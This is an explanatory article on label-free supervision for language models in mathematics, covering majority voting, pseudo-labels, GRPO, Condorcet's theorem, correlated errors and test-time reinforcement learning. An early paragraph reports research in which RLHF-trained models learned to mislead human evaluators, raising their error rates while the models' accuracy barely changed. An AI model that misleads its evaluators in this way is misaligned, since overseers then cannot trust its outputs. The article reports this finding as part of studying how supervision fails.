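# Unique answers, majority voting and label-free supervision in mathematics

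## What a single checkable answer provides

Label-free supervision is a family of methods for training a language model, or for choosing among its responses, without being given the correct answers. The methods instead use a label-free signal, which is a score or training target that comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities. The simplest signal is agreement. For example, one can sample forty responses to an arithmetic problem and treat the most common final answer as correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this vote under the name self-consistency. Other methods reward the model's confidence in a response or, like Internal Coherence Maximization, search for a set of labels that fit together. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, where a problem usually has one correct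 answer and a program can compare two answers almost instantly.

People usually supervise a model by writing correct answers or rating its responses. This costs money, and it fails where people cannot tell a good response from a bad one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this failure before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human ratings and train the language model to score well on it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to choose between two answers about a long passage, and they could see the model's choice and its argument. In one setup, their error rate rose from 42.9% before RLHF to 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance, while the model's accuracy barely changed. On programming problems, with ten minutes per program, the error rate rose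 from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to experts with more time.

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) concluded that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate model output without help. Expert time has since become scarce in mathematics too. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that experts need a long time to review hundreds of papers. For tasks that people cannot reliably demonstrate or judge, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language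 Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training draw on what the model has already learned.

### Rollouts, rewards and pseudo-labels

A language model writes a response by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from probabilities it computes, so the same question can yield different responses. A rollout is one complete response. A reference answer is the known correct answer to a problem, such as one from an answer key. A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a rollout. In mathematics, it is usually 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

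Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rewards, describe how a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns rewards into training. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one question and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and two of eight rollouts end in the correct 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward,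 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Without an answer key, the training procedure needs a substitute for the correct answer, 408. A pseudo-label is an answer or label that a model produced and that the training procedure then treats as correct. If three of the six wrong rollouts agree on 398, and no other answer appears as often, a majority vote makes 398 the pseudo-label, and the same formula then raises the probability of a wrong answer. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) treats this noise in majority-vote pseudo-labels as the main limitation to overcome. A label-free signal doesn't have to use pseudo-labels. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one method that weights each response by the model's own probability and never picks a winning answer.

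### Four properties in one phrase

"One checkable answer" bundles four properties that usually occur together in school and competition mathematics. Elsewhere they come apart.

A question has a unique answer when all correct responses give the same final answer, up to equivalent notation. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates its own problems, writes this condition as $|\mathcal{S}(p)| = 1$, where $\mathcal{S}(p)$ is the set of all correct solutions to problem $p$. For a vote, only the final answer has to be unique. Correct derivations can differ and still reach the same answer, and Wang and colleagues built self-consistency on that observation.

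A sameness test is a rule that decides whether two responses give the same answer, without needing to know which answer is right. It has to take little compute, because a vote sorts every response into a group. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses per question, took the first number after the words "The answer is" in each, and counted. The rule should also be transitive, so that if $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, then $a$ matches $c$. Numerical equality is transitive, but "within 1% of each other" is not, so the groups it produces depend on the order of comparison. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 research-level problems, treats uniqueness and sameness separately. It requires every problem to have a unique closed-form solution, and it uses separate programs to handle solutions with several equivalent forms.

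Even in mathematics, differences in notation can make it hard to check whether two answers are the same. A program that compares strings treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites. Errors in locating the final answer inside a response can also shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

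Wrong answers scatter when none of them is nearly as common among the rollouts as the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 35 wrong values. Each wrong value gets 2%, so a vote over enough rollouts finds the correct answer even though most rollouts are wrong. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning processes "tend to have greater agreement in their final answer than incorrect processes". Gupta and Joshi ran an experiment with a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to rollouts that match the most frequent answer. At the start of training, only 37% of the most frequent answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong rollouts rarely matched a wrong majority. Scatter depends on both the model and the question. Even when a problem has infinitely many possible wrong answers, a model's wrong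 answers won't scatter if most of them come from one tempting mistake.

An independent check decides whether a response is correct without relying on the outputs or probabilities of the model under test. A test of whether two answers match becomes an independent check once someone supplies a reference answer. Other checks examine the response directly, for instance by substituting a proposed root into the equation. Agreement among forty rollouts from one model is not an independent check, because they all come from the same training and can contain the same mistake.

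An independent check can still wrongly reject or wrongly accept an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Label-free methods train without reference answers, but researchers still need a check afterwards to find out whether the method worked. Some systems use a check during training. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), voting selects a candidate answer and a formal verifier determines whether it can earn a positive reward.

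### Harder cases

The table sets a plain arithmetic problem beside six tasks that lack at least one of the properties.

| Task | Unique correct answer | Cheap sameness test | Scattered wrong answers | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 17 × 24 | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes: calculate it |
| Give a root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | No: 2 and 3 | Yes | Partly: sign errors lead to −2 and −3 | Yes: substitute the value |
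| Construct a graph with property P | Usually not | Depends on what counts as the same graph | Usually | Yes, if a program can test P |
| Prove this theorem | No: many proofs | No | Unclear without a sameness test | Strong for formal proofs, weaker for prose |
| Answer a four-option question | Yes | Yes | No: only three wrong values | Usually an answer key |
| Translate a paragraph | No | No | Yes, but good translations scatter too | Weak: human or model raters |
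| Label a contested political claim true or false | Disputed | Yes | No: two labels in all | None that both sides accept |

The quadratic factors as (x − 2)(x − 3), so 2 and 3 are both correct when a model is asked for a root. Suppose it answers 2 in 60% of its rollouts and 3 in the other 40%. A majority vote returns 2, which is fine if the user only needs one root, but a reward for agreeing with the majority gives 0 to every correct rollout that ends in 3. The ambiguity comes entirely from the wording, and asking for the larger root or the set of all roots makes the answer unique again. BeyondBench includes special handling for problems with several valid solutions so that models do not lose credit for a correct but unconventional one. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists answers with more than one valid value, such as "5 or 13", among the common failures of rule-based checkers.

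Graph construction problems can have many more correct answers. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. There are 70 correct edge lists for a graph on six numbered vertices in which every vertex has exactly two neighbors. Of these, 60 form a hexagon and 10 form two separate triangles. A short program can check any of them by counting neighbors. In a vote over edge lists, every rollout could easily be correct without any two agreeing. Treating graphs that differ only in their numbering as the same reduces the 70 to two, but that comparison is more demanding and still leaves more than one correct answer.

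*MathConstruct* (2025) is a benchmark of such construction problems. The paper reviews around 3,500 problems from 20 competitions, discards most of them because they don't ask for a construction, and provides a verification function for each one it keeps. It acknowledges that tests of these functions can hardly cover every possible wrong solution, and reports that its parser could not read some correct solutions because of their format. The approach also works when no reference answer exists. HorizonMath, the benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), includes constructions that mathematicians have not yet found, and a deterministic program can still test whether a proposed object has the required properties.

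Comparing rollouts for sameness also fails for proofs, but for a different reason. Every attempt to prove a theorem, valid or not, ends in the same statement, so the last lines all match even though the full texts probably all differ. The proofs themselves therefore have to be checked, and the quality of the check depends on the form of the proof. Proofs in ordinary prose are checked by a person or another model. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests model verifiers on recent olympiad problems, on the grounds that verifiers matter more where no reference answer is available. In an example of verifier failure from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verifier rejects a valid proof because it uses closed intervals instead of the expected open ones, although the two are equivalent for the purpose.

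A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, gets a far stricter check, because a small core program tests every logical step. Gupta and Joshi point out that this check covers the formal statement but cannot show that the statement expresses the intended problem. The Lean code can also differ from the written proof. After OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

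Four-option questions have a unique answer and a trivial sameness test, but wrong answers can fall on only three options. If a model is right 30% of the time, at least one wrong option gets more than 23% of its answers, and a tempting one needs only a little more than an even share of the wrong answers to win the vote. Two wrong rollouts also match at least a third of the time, so a match is weaker evidence of correctness than a match on a five-digit number would be. With two options, all wrong rollouts agree, and the vote favors the correct answer only if the model gives it more than half the time.

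Translation is an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable responses and no simple test of whether two responses are the same. Voting works only when correct responses agree and wrong ones do not, but two good translations of a paragraph will seldom match word for word. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of answers. They thought it could extend to open text if somebody defined a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other. Such a measure would make it possible to compare translations, but it would not make the best translation unique or provide a way to check whether a translation is correct.

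The political claim is more likely to mislead, because a voting program can run on it without difficulty. If the claim is "The voting age should be sixteen" and the labels are true and false, the program can compare labels perfectly, and all forty rollouts may agree. But people dispute which label is correct, and some dispute whether a claim about what ought to happen can be correct at all. Unanimous agreement would show which way the model leans, but no procedure that both sides accept could show whether that leaning is right.

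### Checkable and unique are different properties

Unlike the 70 graphs, which are checkable but not unique, some questions have a single correct answer that no one can check. Whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is true has always had one correct answer, but mathematicians had no way to check it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece, still calls the proof a claim and expects close scrutiny.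 If the proof stands, the answer has been checkable since 2026, but only by machine, because the code is too long for anyone to read. A vote among rollouts would very likely have returned "true" years earlier, because most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but it would have added no evidence.

This difference determines which rewards a training procedure can use. A program that counts neighbors can give a reward of 1 to any of the 70 graphs, so it works even when a problem has many correct answers. Majority voting doesn't need a checker, but it gives 0 to every correct graph outside the most common group.

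## Voting over sampled answers

Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the token it rates most probable and so produces one fixed response. They begin by showing the model a few worked examples, eight for the arithmetic tasks, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model then generates $m$ rollouts for the same question, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the reasoning to vary. A parser takes the final answer $a_i$ from rollout $i$ and drops the reasoning. The procedure returns

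$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if rollout $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of rollouts behind an answer.

Counting helps because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over all the reasoning paths $r$ that end in $a$:

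$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

Suppose the model's most likely path on 17 × 24 has probability 0.2 and ends in 398, while five other paths, with probability 0.1 each, end in the correct answer, 408. Greedy decoding would probably follow the most likely path to 398. But if we sampled many rollouts, about half would end in 408, and it would win the vote.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 rollouts, averaged over ten runs. Later models have surpassed both scores, but these results made voting a standard method. Voting helped larger models more, adding 17.9 points for PaLM but only 3.2 for the 20-billion-parameter UL2. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the whole response. This scored 74.1%, about the same as plain counting, because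 the model assigned almost equal probabilities to its correct and incorrect responses.

### When the most common answer is correct

The argument for voting has three premises:

1. Correct lines of reasoning all end in the same answer, so their probabilities add up.
2. The program recognizes when two answers are the same and counts them together.
3. Wrong lines of reasoning end in different answers, so no single wrong answer becomes as probable as the correct one.

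If all three hold, the correct answer is the modal answer, the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and a vote over enough rollouts returns it. The first two premises are about the problem and the program that compares answers. If either fails, the correct rollouts split into groups. For example, if a correct answer has probability 0.4 but its rollouts divide evenly between two notations that the program fails to match, each notation has probability 0.2 and loses to a wrong answer with 0.3. The third premise is about the model's mistakes, and the form of the problem cannot guarantee it.

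Let $p_c$ be the probability of the correct answer and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the probabilities of the wrong ones. As $m$ grows, the share of rollouts behind each answer approaches that answer's probability. With many rollouts, the vote is therefore right only if

$$p_c > \max_j p_j$$

The correct answer has to beat each wrong answer separately, and their total doesn't matter.

| Case | Correct answers | Wrong answers | One rollout is correct | Vote over many rollouts |
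|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 0.3 | Seven at 0.1 each | 30% of the time | Correct |
| One tempting error | 0.3 | One at 0.4, three at 0.1 each | 30% of the time | Wrong |
| Two options | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% of the time | Wrong |
| Two correct answers | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 50% of the time | Wrong |

With scattered errors, forty rollouts would contain on average twelve correct answers and four copies of each wrong one. The only difference in the case with one tempting error is that a single wrong answer takes the place of four, so it averages sixteen copies and outnumbers the correct answer.

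When there are two correct answers, voting does worse than picking a rollout at random. Half of the rollouts would pass an independent check, so a random pick would succeed half the time, but the vote returns the wrong answer, which appears in 30% of rollouts. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes the general failure, in which a correct solution appears among the rollouts but only as one of the less common answers.

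*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong answers cluster in mathematics, taking 200 samples on each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and 128 from AIME, an American school competition. On MATH, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of problems, depending on the model, and in those cases it made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses. On AIME, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 75.8% of problems and made up 20% to 63% of wrong responses. These shares overstate clustering in general, since they come only from problems where a wrong answer won the vote. They do show that when the vote fails on MATH, most of the wrong responses usually give the same answer.

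Self-consistency uses no verifier, so its gain on GSM8K cannot come from verifiers filtering out wrong answers, which is how the same paper explains the success of aggregation in mathematics. The condition on $p_c$ explains the gain better. It also fits the MATH results, where the most common answer was correct on at least 74% of the problems for every model tested.

### Condorcet's theorem and the independence of rollouts

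The oldest mathematical case for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a choice between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each of $m$ voters is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $m$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

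$$P_m = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

If eleven voters are each right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is correct about 75% of the time, and with 101 such voters it is correct about 98% of the time. At $p = 0.4$, these figures fall to about 25% and 2%. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more accurate when $p$ is above 0.5 and less accurate when it is below.

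*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the condition $p > 1/2$ to votes among language-model agents. When there are more than two possible answers, this condition is stricter than necessary. A correct answer with more than half the votes always wins, but one with 30% can also win if the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

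Critics of the theorem usually target its independence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Using premises they consider defensible, they derive the weaker result that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Human voters read the same newspapers and talk to one another, but rollouts from one model are independent given the question, because each uses fresh random draws from the same probabilities and none has access to the others. When a vote over many rollouts fails, it is because the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer to that question than the correct one.

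This independence holds only within a single question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.6. With many rollouts, the majority vote is right on every question in the first half and wrong on every question in the second, so its accuracy is 0.5, lower than that of a single rollout. Pooled over all the questions, the errors of two rollouts also have a correlation of 0.375. This correlation arises entirely because some questions are harder for the model than others.

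*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that majority voting is the best possible rule for equally accurate agents whose answers are independent given the correct label, and applies this result to repeated samples from one model. The proof does not cover the example above, because the rollouts there are independent given the question but not given the label alone. An appendix extends the paper's theory to a setting that does not assume independence given the label.

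Raising the sampling temperature makes less probable tokens more likely, but it rarely changes a model's most common answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, that answer changed in only 2.9% of the question–model pairs.

### Votes across several models

Recent evidence suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, so that shared correct answers don't count as correlation. It finds more agreement between models from the same developer, models with the same base architecture, and accurate models. A panel of the strongest models may therefore make less varied errors than a panel of weaker ones.

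In mathematics, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also ran a test with no correct answers, in which they gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models, corrected for chance, was as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, but a shared tendency to favor certain letters might. Such a tendency would distort votes on multiple-choice questions more than votes on problems with numerical answers.

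*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate. Across 568 questions, the mean pairwise correlation was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Even so, with correlations this high, a second or third model adds little to the first.

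The largest test of voting in *Consensus is Not Verification* pooled 25 rollouts from each of five open-weight models, for a total of 125 votes per question. The questions came from four benchmarks, and each had two possible answers. None of the voting rules consistently beat a single rollout. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, single rollouts from the five models were right between 10.1% and 28.2% of the time, and each model's own majority vote between 8.7% and 28.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The exam's creators had screened candidate questions against leading models and kept those the models failed, so it is an extreme sample of questions on which models tend to prefer the wrong answer.

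Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call two-answer questions the most favorable setting for this kind of polling. Such questions make votes easy to count, but wrong votes can't scatter because they all go to the same option. The result is strong evidence against voting on true-or-false questions where models share misconceptions, but much weaker evidence about voting on problems with thousands of possible answers.

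### Dividing the error into bias and variation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate what more rollouts can fix from what they cannot. They derive the split for questions with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of rollouts. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout is correct. Two quantities then describe the vote on a question:

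- The population-majority bias $B$ is 1 if the modal answer is wrong ($\rho < 1/2$) and 0 if it is right ($\rho > 1/2$).
- The finite-rollout variation $V_m$ is the probability that a vote over $m$ rollouts returns something other than the modal answer.

If the modal answer is right, the vote errs exactly when it misses the modal answer, which has probability $V_m$. If the modal answer is wrong, the vote errs exactly when it returns the modal answer, which has probability $1 - V_m$. The probability of an error is therefore

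$$U_m = (1-B)\,V_m + B\,(1-V_m) = B + (1-2B)\,V_m$$

The derivation needs exactly two options, so that a vote that avoids the wrong answer must return the right one. With more options, the vote could avoid one wrong answer and still return another.

The variation shrinks quickly. Write the probability of the modal answer as $1/2 + \delta$, where $\delta = |\rho - 1/2|$. The vote misses this answer only if its share among the rollouts falls below one half, which is at least $\delta$ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, then gives

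$$V_m \le \exp(-2m\delta^2)$$

For $\rho = 0.6$ the bound is $\exp(-0.02m)$. With 11 rollouts the bound is 0.80, far above the exact value of about 0.25 from Condorcet's formula. With 501 rollouts it is below 0.0001. The same numbers apply at $\rho = 0.4$, but there a smaller $V_m$ means the vote is more reliably wrong. If $\delta$ is at least some fixed $\gamma > 0$ on every question, the average error of the vote differs by at most $\exp(-2m\gamma^2)$ from the share of questions on which the model prefers the wrong answer. More rollouts bring the error closer to that share, which stays the same.

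How much variation remains at a realistic $m$ depends on the question. Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 rollouts from a small mathematics model on each of 83 problems from AMC, another American competition. On some problems the rollouts were almost unanimous, while on others they split among so many answers that a new set could easily have produced a different winner. Extra rollouts are worth generating for the split problems, but on a nearly unanimous problem they will almost certainly give the same answer, right or wrong.

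Nobody can detect the bias from the votes alone. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3 on two questions, and the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. Both questions produce the same distribution of votes for every $m$, so any rule that uses only the vote counts treats them alike and is wrong about at least one of them as $m$ grows. Agreement can still predict correctness on average. If a model's unanimous answers have been right 95% of the time on similar questions, its next unanimous answer is probably right too. But measuring that 95% requires reference answers, and the figure doesn't identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

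### What extra information can buy

If the votes do not contain enough information, the voters could supply more. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, they ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. People therefore predict even more yes votes than there are, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

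The paper also proves that adding each voter's confidence to the votes isn't always enough, even when every voter reasons perfectly. It pairs the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. In a simple model of the two questions, the voters start from different background beliefs, but the votes and confidences come out identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
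|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. Across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items for which Prelec and colleagues had also collected confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The rule corrects for shared knowledge, which a majority vote counts once per person. All the art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so although one professional judging a $100,000 work had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, a majority did so only 10% of the time.

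The surprisingly popular rule depends on a minority who know the answer and also know that most others do not. Rollouts from one model all use the same parameters, so they are unlikely to contain such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes to each question, and the rule gave no consistent improvement. In their main text, they report that the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam but no more often than chance on other benchmarks. In an appendix, they instead claim large gains for the rule on the exam, but the results for individual models there show a gain of at most about five points over majority voting. If the main text is right, a user would need reference answers to know whether to follow the rule or reverse it. Ai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their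 model of a panel of language models, the rule gives the correct answer no larger an expected advantage than majority voting does.

### Weighting the votes

Information about accuracy is more useful when the voters are different models. For $K$ possible answers, Ai and colleagues show that the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

under their independence assumption. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time about 0.41, so one strong model can outvote five weak ones. For rollouts from a single model all the weights are equal, and the rule reduces to an ordinary vote. Measuring $x$ takes reference answers. The paper also estimates it from the pattern of agreement among models and reports consistent gains over majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal-health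 dataset. The estimates could still favor a model that shares the panel's common mistakes, because agreement on an error looks the same as agreement on the truth.

Rollouts from the same model can be weighted by confidence. A correct minority of 30% overturns a 70% majority only if its average weight is more than 7/3 times the majority's. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such weights with gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks, with 16 samples per prompt. Weighting each vote by a stated confidence from 0 to 10 beat both a plain majority and weights of 3, 2 and 1 for three verbal confidence levels. The paper describes this as an illustration and advises validating the weights on the intended task. In the larger comparison by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, confidence weighting helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

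In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) measure each voter's confidence by how much its rollouts agree, and let uncertain voters pass their votes on. For each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, they took 128 rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight, with each group acting as one voter. A group keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its vote for its most common answer and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. The fraction is larger when the group's eight rollouts agree. The receiving groups do the same with the votes passed to them, until every vote has settled on an answer.

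This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Choosing correctly whenever at least one group had the right answer would have given 44.7%. The 40.7% baseline is a vote among the 16 group winners that counts every tie as an error, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties. A plain vote over all 128 rollouts would have fewer ties and be a better comparison.

The paper also works out when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose $n_A$ groups vote for answer A and a smaller number $n_B$ for answer B, with $n = n_A + n_B$, and all the groups on one side behave alike. Let $\lambda$ be the share of a side's delegated votes that crosses to the other side, and let $r = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ be the ratio of what each group delegates to what it keeps. B wins exactly when

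$$n\,(r_A \lambda_A - r_B \lambda_B) > n_A - n_B$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the correct one. The left side of the formula came to about 5.4 and the right side to 4, so delegation reversed the vote. The ten groups had used unrelated arguments and passed more than half of their delegated votes to the six, whose arguments were similar. Across the questions without a lopsided majority, the formula predicted the winner 96.5% of the time, but it doesn't account for which answer is correct. On an engineering question that split the groups seven to seven, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and delegation chose their answer.

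Over the whole test, delegation corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 correct ones. Agreement within a group was a useful guide on average, since a correct group scored higher than an incorrect one about 70% of the time. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did worse than chance, at 47%. Sakai and colleagues then tried to identify, without reference answers, the questions on which the more consistent groups were wrong. In a pilot on 100 questions, their two methods for choosing a weighting rule answered two and three more questions correctly than majority voting, no better than always using the standard rule. A selector with access to the reference answers gained six.

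## Majority vote as a training reward

A majority vote selects an answer but leaves the model unchanged. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the vote to train models, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. They trained models on a benchmark's questions without the reference answers, then tested them on the same questions.

### From votes to updates

For each question, one round of TTRL has five steps:

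1. The model generates 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each rollout that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other rollout gets 0.
5. The training algorithm updates the model on 32 of the 64 rollouts.

The next round samples from the updated model, so the pseudo-labels can change during training. Older self-training methods usually fixed their labels before training began.

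The update comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their work on mathematical reasoning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead, which is why, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it often needs many more samples per question. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage formula depends on a single number, the share $p$ of rollouts that earn the reward. Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$, each rewarded rollout gets the advantage $A_+$ and each of the others gets $A_-$:

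$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If an answer wins the vote with 12 of 16 rollouts, each of the 12 gets an advantage of about +0.58. If it wins with only 4 of 16, each of the 4 gets about +1.73. The total is about 6.9 in both cases. GRPO therefore gives the narrow win as much total weight as the broad one, although a new sample is more likely to produce a different winner when the win is narrow.

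Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this with a related method that trains on pairs of rollouts, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. When the votes on a question are scattered, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current model already ranks in the same order as the pseudo-label, which makes the update more cautious. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It cannot help when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer, because the votes then look reliable.

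The advantages determine how the model's parameters $\theta$ change. If $\pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$ is the probability of rollout $y_{ij}$ on question $x_i$, the question contributes the gradient

$$g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Each term points in the direction that makes one rollout more probable, or less probable if its advantage is negative. GRPO sums these gradients over a batch of questions and takes a step in the resulting direction. It also limits how far the probabilities can move before the model generates new rollouts.

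### Gains in mathematics and on multiple-choice questions

Zuo and colleagues trained six models separately on each of four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of single rollouts that were correct before and after training on three of these benchmarks. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems with short final answers, while GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

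| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

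The contrast is sharpest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tripled its score on AIME 2024 but lost 1.4 points on GPQA. The answer format could explain this, since wrong votes can spread over hundreds of numbers in AIME but only three options in GPQA. A lack of knowledge could also explain it, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a mathematics model, and sampling more answers to a chemistry question won't supply a fact the model never learned. The other five models all gained on GPQA, by 1.2 to 4.9 points.

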